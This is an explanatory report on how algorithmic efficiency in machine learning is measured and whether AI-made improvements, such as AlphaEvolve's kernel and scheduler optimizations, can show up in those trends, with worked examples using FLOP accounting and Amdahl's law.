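# Whether AI-made optimizations of machine learning show up in aggregate efficiency trends

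## What efficiency trends measure and how fast they move

In machine learning, efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It has risen quickly for more than a decade. Researchers find better model architectures, optimizers and training data, so each year they can match the previous year's results with a fraction of the computation. Until recently, people made nearly all of these improvements, but AI systems now make some of them too. They speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips, schedule work across data centers and propose training methods, and at some laboratories they write most of the research code.

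In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had cut Gemini's own training time by 1%. Estimates of how much the whole field's efficiency improves in a year are far larger, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI. Whether gains of about 1% could show up in that trend depends on what the trend measures and how precisely it has been estimated.

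### The units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

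Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per floating-point operation (FLOP), not per hour or dollar. If last year's training recipe needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's needs 2.5 × 10²³, efficiency has risen 4-fold. "Algorithmic" is used loosely here to cover everything in the recipe except raw compute, including the choice and cleaning of the training text.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A run that uses three times the FLOP of a base-year run and a recipe twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates how fast effective compute grows for the field as a whole. Each year, chips' compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on them about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective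 compute, which the paper rounds down to 10.

Products like that are easier to handle as log growth, the natural logarithm of a growth factor, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs of its factors. The three factors above have logs of 0.405, 0.916 and 1.099, which add up to 2.42, the log of 11.25. On this scale, a 1% saving is 0.01 and 6-fold growth in a year is 1.79.

### Holding the loss fixed

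Researchers estimate efficiency by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much compute methods from successive years needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that newer methods could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute.

The traditional yardstick for language models is the loss on a fixed body of text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. (Perplexity, also used in this literature, is the exponential of the loss.) In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses text.

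The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-used text collections. Few of these models reached exactly the same loss, so a direct comparison was impossible and the team fitted a curve instead. They started from a known scaling law,

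L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

in which the loss L falls toward a floor E as parameters and data increase. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2023 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. The fit yields a doubling time for effective parameters, T_N, and one for effective data, T_D. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add: 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

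The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given loss is about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This equals a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, usually quoted as 3-fold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The team chose the statistical model behind this estimate after comparing around 90 versions. It assumes a constant rate of progress over the entire period, so it can give an average speed but cannot show whether progress sped up.

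This figure is out of date, partly because the data stop in 2023 and partly because it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then put models through post-training, above all reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and produces much of the recent skill in mathematics and coding. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, so measuring efficiency by loss alone would show no progress between them. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the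 index.

### Holding a capability score fixed

The alternative is to fix a capability score and ask how much compute it takes to reach it. The trouble is that most benchmarks last a year or two before the best models max them out, so no single test spans the period of interest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by stitching tests together. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and assumed

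score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through the others. Epoch publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To convert capability gains into efficiency gains, they modeled capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Algorithmic progress is a rise in b. They estimated k from families of models that share one recipe and differ in size, because only compute changes within a family. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a log growth in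 efficiency of 1.77 a year, or about 6-fold.

The result depends almost entirely on k, which is estimated from twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. The full range across families is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Other reasonable methods also change the central figure. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the rate at the capability frontier to 2.7-fold, but this method has a known bias because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of the gains from better recipes are attributed to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20-fold.

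The team also checked directly, by taking narrow bands of capability and looking for later models that reached the same band with less compute. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They trusted this less than the main method, citing GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were a monthly rate of algorithmic progress, it would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

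Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, mainly uses the direct approach. Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score threshold, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A subjectively weighted mean of the slopes gives a reduction in compute of about 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, and the median gives 16-fold.

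One commenter argued that the result depended on two models notorious for their heavy use of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the point. A second, stronger objection was that the individual slopes range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which is too wide for a reliable method. The median is the safer of Scher's two figures because a single extreme slope has little effect on it.

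| Estimate | Held fixed | Models covered | Yearly gain | Uncertainty | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) | 1.04 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Capability score | 2023–2025, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.79 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct check | Band of capability scores | 2023–2025, later and cheaper models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 | 2.30 |
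| Scher | Score threshold | 2023–2025, later and cheaper models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (Scher's 80% interval around an overall guess of 20) | 2.8 to 4.1 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Post-training explains part of the gap between the loss-based figure and the others, but less than one might expect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also include post-training. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, using data from the evaluation nonprofit METR. They get about 3.5-fold a year. (They too warn about a thin base: their link between compute and capability comes from two model families.)

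A larger part of the gap comes from the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. Scher's figure measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up know the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). Frontier progress is measured by how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody trains that hypothetical model, so the estimate always involves extrapolating a curve. Commenters on Scher's post raised two other reasons that catch-up rates overstate the efficiency of later models. Developers tune newer models more closely to popular benchmarks, and reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, shift some compute from training to use, which a count of training FLOP excludes.

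The measured rate also depends on the accuracy threshold, even when the method is unchanged. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image-recognition test halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

The measured rate also depends on the scale of the training run, because some innovations help only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most past gains to a few innovations. At the performance of a 10¹⁵-FLOP model, it measured a total improvement of only 7.9-fold over an older type of network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold,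 and better models had cut it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Frontier runs are more than a million times larger, so a slower rate at this size is unsurprising.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how an AI company would probably calculate its own rate of efficiency improvement. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Based on its 2025 scaling curve, the company estimates that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it instead trained a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold. The 2026 algorithms are the same in both calculations,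 but the first gain is larger because the company used them with more compute.

Frontier rates are the relevant ones for judging what AI contributes at the leading laboratories, and 6-fold a year is a usable central figure, though it is not a measurement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, give a range of 2- to 6-fold. The spread matters for predicting whether AI research could accelerate itself without extra compute or researchers. In the model of this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together, and published values of that rate differ by an order of magnitude.

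### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

All of the capability-based estimates require knowing how much compute went into each model, but the leading companies keep those numbers secret, so outsiders guess. On December 4, 2026, in the same article that discusses loss, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day and added that some models took far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes reinforcement learning. A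 reply there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

If the estimates of F are too high, the effect on the trend depends on whether the error changed over time. In the equation C = k log F + b, overestimating F means underestimating b. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, b would be too low throughout, but its slope over time would be unaffected. If the overestimates have grown, the measured slope is too shallow. Suppose the estimate was correct for a 2024 model and three times too high for a 2026 model. Measured efficiency growth would then be too low by a factor of √3, about 1.7, in each of the two years, and a true rate of 10-fold a year would look like 6-fold. The disclosure is therefore a reason to lean toward the upper part of the frontier range, at least for Anthropic.

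It is unclear how far this applies to other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan's claim also reverses an older finding by Ho and colleagues, who concluded in a 2024 paper that growing compute contributed more to language models than better algorithms did from 2012 to 2023. Both can be right, because compute grew by many orders of magnitude in that period and the earlier method left out post-training. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Experiments need it even when the final training run is modest.

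### AI's share and a change of pace

Kaplan credits algorithms rather than compute, but does not say who or what found the algorithms. This leaves open what share of the yearly gain in efficiency comes from AI systems, and whether those systems have made the yearly gain larger. People often answer one of these questions with evidence for the other.

AI can account for a larger share of efficiency gains when the trend stays the same than when it steepens, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people alone had been improving efficiency 6-fold a year, a log growth of 1.79, and AI systems then begin to contribute 0.36 a year. If people carry on as before, the total rises to 2.15, or 8.6-fold a year. The trend steepens, and AI's share is about a sixth. But people may instead hand some of their own work over to AI, so that their contribution falls to 1.43. The total then stays at 1.79 and the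 trend doesn't change, although AI's share is a fifth, larger than in the first case.

AI could be making a difference even if the trend is flat. Research ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect Tadepalli includes in the model, so the rate might fall without AI contributions.

A trend can also steepen for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues attribute a faster rise in capabilities after 2024 to the spread of reasoning models, a technique that human researchers developed. The cause of a more recent acceleration is less clear. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined a series of losses that OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,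 roughly seven times as fast. But a plot of loss against release date doesn't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, or show which methods came from AI.

Measuring AI's share of efficiency gains requires an inventory of the improvements AI systems made, including how much each one saved and what people would have achieved without AI. Detecting a change of pace requires a series of measurements long and precise enough to distinguish a new trend from noise. This is hard because current estimates of the earlier rate range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

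## Which measurements a kernel, a scheduler or an algorithm can change

An inventory of AI-made improvements needs one set of accounts, because a faster program, a better-run data center and a better training method act on different quantities. For a single training run, the accounts are

effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time × algorithmic efficiency.

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by peak speed, utilization and time. Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can perform, and utilization is the fraction of that peak the run achieves. Time includes only the hours spent on work that ends up in the final model. Algorithmic efficiency determines how much capability that compute produces.

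*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, gives real values for everything but algorithmic efficiency. Pretraining used 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. Each chip has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run averaged 18% of that. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the final model kept. Crashes, restarts, lost work and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

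### What each contribution changes

A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, and a faster one raises utilization. Reflection's engineers found that one kernel took up so much of each chip that the programs passing data between chips had to wait. Switching to another version cut the time for each training step by 10%. Each step still required the same amount of arithmetic, so utilization rose by about a ninth.

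*AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's paper on its coding agent, describes an optimization of a matrix multiplication kernel. Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. The agent wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, optimizing only for running time. The rule doesn't change the underlying mathematical operation.

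Schedulers affect the number of usable chips. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines across the company's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, which strands any idle processor capacity. AlphaEvolve's scoring function favors machines on which a job would take a small and balanced share of the free processor capacity and memory. The function considers only those two resources, so it is unclear how many AI chips it freed for training.

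AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, to save area and power. A simpler circuit raises peak speed only if designers use the saved area and power to add more circuits or run them faster. Standard design software found the same simplification later in the process, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

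Reliability work increases productive time. Reflection relaunched Beam's pretraining run for the last fifth of its steps with accumulated fixes, such as better detection of faulty hardware. The share of time that was productive rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which by itself yields 26% more training per day.

A better training method raises algorithmic efficiency. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, isolates this term in one of its tasks. An agent must minimize the operations per token needed to train a small language model while keeping its loss below a fixed threshold. The benchmark counts operations on the uncompiled model, so a faster kernel does not lower the count. The count leaves out optimizer updates, so an agent could choose an optimizer that does more arithmetic per step without the extra work affecting its score.

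Research code, such as a script that launches experiments or analyzes their results, speeds up the search for improvements to all five terms but doesn't change any of them itself.

A kernel speedup, however large, cannot change a trend measured in capability per FLOP. If a new kernel doubles utilization, the same run finishes in half the time but uses the same number of operations and produces the same model. If the developer instead trains for the original time, the model is better, but its training uses twice the FLOP. In Ho and colleagues' equation C = k log F + b, the kernel raises F and leaves b unchanged. The same holds for a scheduler or a faster chip.

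Kernels can also affect algorithmic efficiency, because they influence which model designs are practical. Early versions of Beam used a wider attention component, but Reflection found a correctness problem in the best available kernel for it. The team switched to a narrower component that more kernels supported, after experiments showed no loss of quality. If the narrower design had been better or worse per FLOP, the switch would have changed algorithmic efficiency. Announcements can also be unclear about which measurement improved. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which could mean more operations per second, fewer operations, or both.

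### Two ways of estimating training compute

A kernel can still affect a capability-per-FLOP trend through an error in the FLOP count, which outsiders often have to estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database that many trend studies use, describes two main methods.

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

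The other method multiplies chip-time by the hardware's peak speed and utilization. OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100 chip-days to train. Epoch multiplied this by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The 30% utilization figure is the weak point in the estimate. Epoch gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs, and prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilization. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for language models and 40% for others, but said they were uncertain which rate was best.

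An invented example shows the effect of assuming constant utilization when it has actually changed. In 2025 a company trains a model with 288 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days at 40% utilization. In 2026 it trains the same model again with the same method and data. Better kernels have raised utilization to 50%, so the run takes 80 days. The company publishes its chip-time but not its utilization, and an outsider assumes 40% in both years.

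| Method | 2025 run | 2026 run | Apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations (6 × N × D) | 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Chip-time × peak speed × assumed 40% | 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25-fold |

Counting gives the right answer, but the hardware method makes the 2026 model seem to match its predecessor with a fifth less compute, so the outsider mistakes a kernel improvement for algorithmic progress.

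This error is limited, because utilization can't exceed 100%. A rise from 30% to 50% over three years would add 0.17 a year to log growth, about a tenth of the log growth in the 6-fold yearly trend. Epoch AI found only weak evidence of rising utilization in its data on frontier models, and left utilization out of its main analysis of compute growth because the data were poor and the effect was small.

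Compute estimates can also be too high, as Beam shows. An outsider who knew only Beam's chips and training days, and assumed 40% utilization, would estimate about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 2.9 times the figure derived from Reflection's own measurements, because real utilization was lower and almost a quarter of the cluster's time produced no lasting progress. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of three, so this one would barely qualify. Kaplan wrote that public compute estimates for Claude models have been too high, and low utilization and lost time are one possible reason.

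When a model's hardware and architecture are both secret, Epoch sometimes estimates its compute from its benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in other models. Using these estimates to measure capability per FLOP would be circular, and Epoch advises leaving them out of studies that relate benchmarks to compute.

According to the trade-news site PPC Land, the European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act let companies use either of the two main methods, tracking chip usage or estimating operations from the architecture, within a 30% margin of error. Assuming a utilization rate could push an estimate outside that margin, but a company knows its actual rate.

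### When the count differs from the work

The number of operations a model nominally requires can differ from the number the chips perform. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the first model FLOPs, which are the operations needed for one forward and backward pass whatever the implementation, and the second hardware FLOPs. For each count, dividing the number per second by the chip's peak rate gives a measure of utilization.

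Model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs diverge when a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, so the chips do about four units of work for every three the model requires. "Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" (2022) introduced a way to repeat only the parts that need little computation. For a model with a trillion parameters, this cut the time per step from 94 to 71 seconds and raised model FLOPs utilization from about 43% (as the timings imply) to 56%. Hardware FLOPs utilization was about 57% both before and after, but before the change a quarter of the work was repetition. The method therefore reduces the number of hardware FLOPs but doesn't change an estimate made with 6 × N × D.

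Algorithms that multiply matrices with fewer multiplications are a harder case, because the reduction comes from a mathematical discovery. Multiplying two matrices the ordinary way, with each cut into four blocks, takes eight block multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and 18 additions. His method can be applied again inside each block, so the reduction compounds. Two applications multiply a pair of 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

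Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program. Pogue and Nicolici (2025), in *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, note that by operation count alone, Strassen's method should be faster than standard multiplication for matrices at least 16 elements wide. In the studies they reviewed, the width at which it became faster on ordinary processors and graphics chips ranged from 896 to 20,000. The method's additions create intermediate matrices that the chip has to write to memory and read back. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) is more positive, citing two effective versions for graphics chips.

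Large language models use large matrices. GPT-3's internal vectors have 12,288 elements, well above most of the thresholds. But developers split these matrices across chips, and an eight-way split leaves some pieces only 1,536 wide in one dimension. Any gain at that size is doubtful.

If such a method did speed up training, which measurement improved would depend on how operations are counted. The formula 6 × N × D assumes ordinary multiplication, so the FLOP count would stay the same and the gain would appear as higher utilization. One level of Strassen's method could in principle push utilization to 114%. *Multiword matrix multiplication over large finite fields in floating-point arithmetic* (2026) uses the same convention to compare methods that perform different numbers of operations, dividing the ordinary operation count by the running time to get an "effective" rate. If an analyst instead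 counted the operations performed, the FLOP count would fall and the gain would appear as higher algorithmic efficiency.

Pogue and Nicolici built Strassen's method into custom circuits. Each level of the method reduces the number of multipliers needed for the same throughput by one-eighth. A designer could use the freed space to fit more multipliers on a chip, and the algorithm's improvement would then appear as higher peak speed.

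### Measures that register systems work

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability covers all five terms. Faster kernels, fewer crashes and better training methods all reduce the chip-hours a developer pays for. Chip prices, electricity prices and rental discounts also affect the cost. The bigger difficulty is that developers tend to spend their savings on a larger run, so the newest model can cost more to train every year while the cost of any given capability falls.

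Prices charged to users are easier to observe. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the price of running the whole test. This matters because a reasoning model can charge less per token than an older model and still cost more per answer. They then fitted

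log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches a score between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. For models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

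Several things besides efficiency lower prices, and the team tried to remove the effects of two of them. To limit the effect of shrinking profit margins, they used only open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any provider can run them. This reduced the estimated yearly price decline on the science test to 4.6-fold. Adjusting for cheaper hardware left 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, which they call algorithmic progress. The hardware adjustment assumes that costs fall 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch analysis they cite gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. Using that figure would leave about 3.5-fold.

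The choice of models matters more. When the team included every open-weight model, not just the record-setters, the price at a fixed score on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware would account for more than that. Adjusting for it gave a figure of 0.85-fold, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, which leaves no sign of algorithmic progress. The team argues that the broader group includes models built for other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the 3-fold figure describes the best offers on the market, not models in general.

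The remainder contains everything except margins and chip prices, including faster kernels and better software for serving many users at once, so it also isn't a measure of capability per FLOP. Tadepalli gives the inference-price figure half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress, and takes its closeness to the pretraining rate as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. The agreement is weak evidence, because the interval is wide and prices reflect systems work that pretraining estimates leave out.

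Token prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it, so a kernel used only in training won't lower them. But training increasingly involves running the model too, because reinforcement learning requires it to generate huge numbers of attempts. Beam's main reinforcement learning run had between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating text for every chip that was training, so a faster inference kernel would have sped up most of that cluster.

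Reported utilization is the most direct evidence of kernel work, but it depends heavily on the job and on what the developer counts. Beam's steady pretraining utilization was 21%. In the next stage, it was 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on sequences of 512,000. Part of that drop may come from Reflection's formula, which leaves out the core attention operations, a growing share of the work as sequences lengthen. Utilization also falls when a company buys chips with a higher peak speed that its software can't yet exploit, even if training gets faster. Comparing utilization between companies or chip generations is therefore weak evidence of whose kernels are better, and a before-and-after measurement on the same model and chips is much more informative.

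| Contribution | Term it changes | Measurement that can show it | Measurement that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training kernel | Utilization | Reported utilization; cost of a training run | Capability per FLOP, if operations are counted |
| Faster inference kernel | Utilization, when serving users and in reinforcement learning | Price at a fixed benchmark score | Pretraining loss per FLOP |
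| Fewer crashes, faster restarts | Time | Productive share of a run; cost of a training run | Steady-state utilization; capability per FLOP |
| Better scheduler | Chips | Work completed by the whole fleet | Utilization within one run; capability per FLOP |
| Simpler circuit | Peak speed, if designers use the savings | Chip specifications; cost of a training run | Utilization; capability per FLOP |
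| Better training method | Algorithmic efficiency | Capability per FLOP; cost at fixed capability | Reported utilization |
| Matrix multiplication with fewer multiplications | Utilization if the count is nominal; algorithmic efficiency if it covers operations performed | Running time on real chips | Capability per nominal FLOP |
| Research code | None directly | Pace of improvement in the other terms | Any measurement of a single run |

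## Converting a reported speedup into a saving for the whole system

Announcements usually give the speedup of the part that changed, such as one kernel. The saving for a whole training run is smaller, because the rest of the run takes as long as before. Amdahl's law converts the speedup of the part into the saving for the whole run.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one part of a program takes a fraction f of the running time, and engineers make that part s times faster. If the original running time is 1, the rest of the program still takes 1 − f and the improved part now takes f/s. The new total is 1 − f + f/s, so

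saving = f(1 − 1/s).

If a part takes a fifth of the total time, making it twice as fast saves 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the total. Making it ten times faster saves 18%, and no speedup of that part can save more than 20%.

Google DeepMind gave both the speedup and the saving for AlphaEvolve's best-known result, so we can solve the law for f. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. With s = 1.23, 1 − 1/s is 0.187, so f is 0.01 divided by 0.187, or about 0.053. The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

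That share is a rough estimate. If "23% speedup" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%. Google DeepMind also rounded the saving, so the true value could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the share between about 3% and 8%. At any of these values, optimizing this one kernel could save only a small part of the total.

Each further speedup of the same part saves less time. After the first improvement, the kernel takes about 4.4% of a slightly shorter run, so a second 23% speedup would cut training time by 0.8%. Larger savings require speeding up many parts. If every part of the run were 23% faster, training time would fall by 19%.

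The law assumes that the parts run one after another, which is only partly true of training. Chips often exchange data while they compute, and if the exchange takes longer than the computation, speeding up the computation saves no time. The law can also underestimate the saving. The kernel that Reflection's engineers replaced in Beam had been delaying the programs that pass data between chips, so replacing it could save more time than the kernel took to run. Timing the whole run before and after a change avoids both problems.

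### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve needs its user to supply a working program, with markers around the code it may change, and an evaluator, which is a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others that serve as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user. A Gemini model replies with edits, each containing a passage of code to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator, stores the new program with its scores, and repeats the cycle.

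The version that *AlphaEvolve* describes used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. Its database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search can return to an older idea when its current line stalls. The system runs small tests first to eliminate broken programs, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing. Google DeepMind also ran the system with components removed, on matrix multiplication and a geometry problem. Results got worse in every case, including when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts.

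The method works only where a program can score the result. Speed is easy to score, which is one reason so many of the reported successes are in infrastructure.

Much of the search is fairly uninventive. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, including OpenEvolve, a public reimplementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas, on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. This matters little for kernels, because choosing good settings is a large part of what human kernel engineers do.

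### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google and elsewhere

The Gemini kernel is the best documented of AlphaEvolve's infrastructure results. Google DeepMind collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel actually needed, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half, timing it on real TPUs. The baseline was the rule Google's experts had written for choosing tile sizes, and the new rule went into production. The automated search took days, which the white paper compares with months of engineering work and the May 2025 announcement of *AlphaEvolve* compares with weeks.

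The scheduling result needs no conversion, because 0.7% is already a figure for the whole system. The search used a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. Google DeepMind then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the rule in production. After Google DeepMind installed it across the fleet, measurements matched the simulator's results. By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year. Google DeepMind writes that it "continuously recovers" 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, meaning a one-time gain that has lasted rather than another 0.7% every year. The saving for AI training alone could be larger or smaller.

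FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's compiler-generated code, which engineers rarely modify by hand. It made the kernel 32% faster (the announcement gives "up to 32.5%") and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. These figures are for one configuration of one model serving users on GPUs. The system checked each candidate on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google DeepMind doesn't give the kernel's share of the running time or say that it deployed the change. If the kernel took 20% of the running time, a 32% speedup would save a little under 5% of the total. The result isn't evidence of savings in pretraining, which runs different code.

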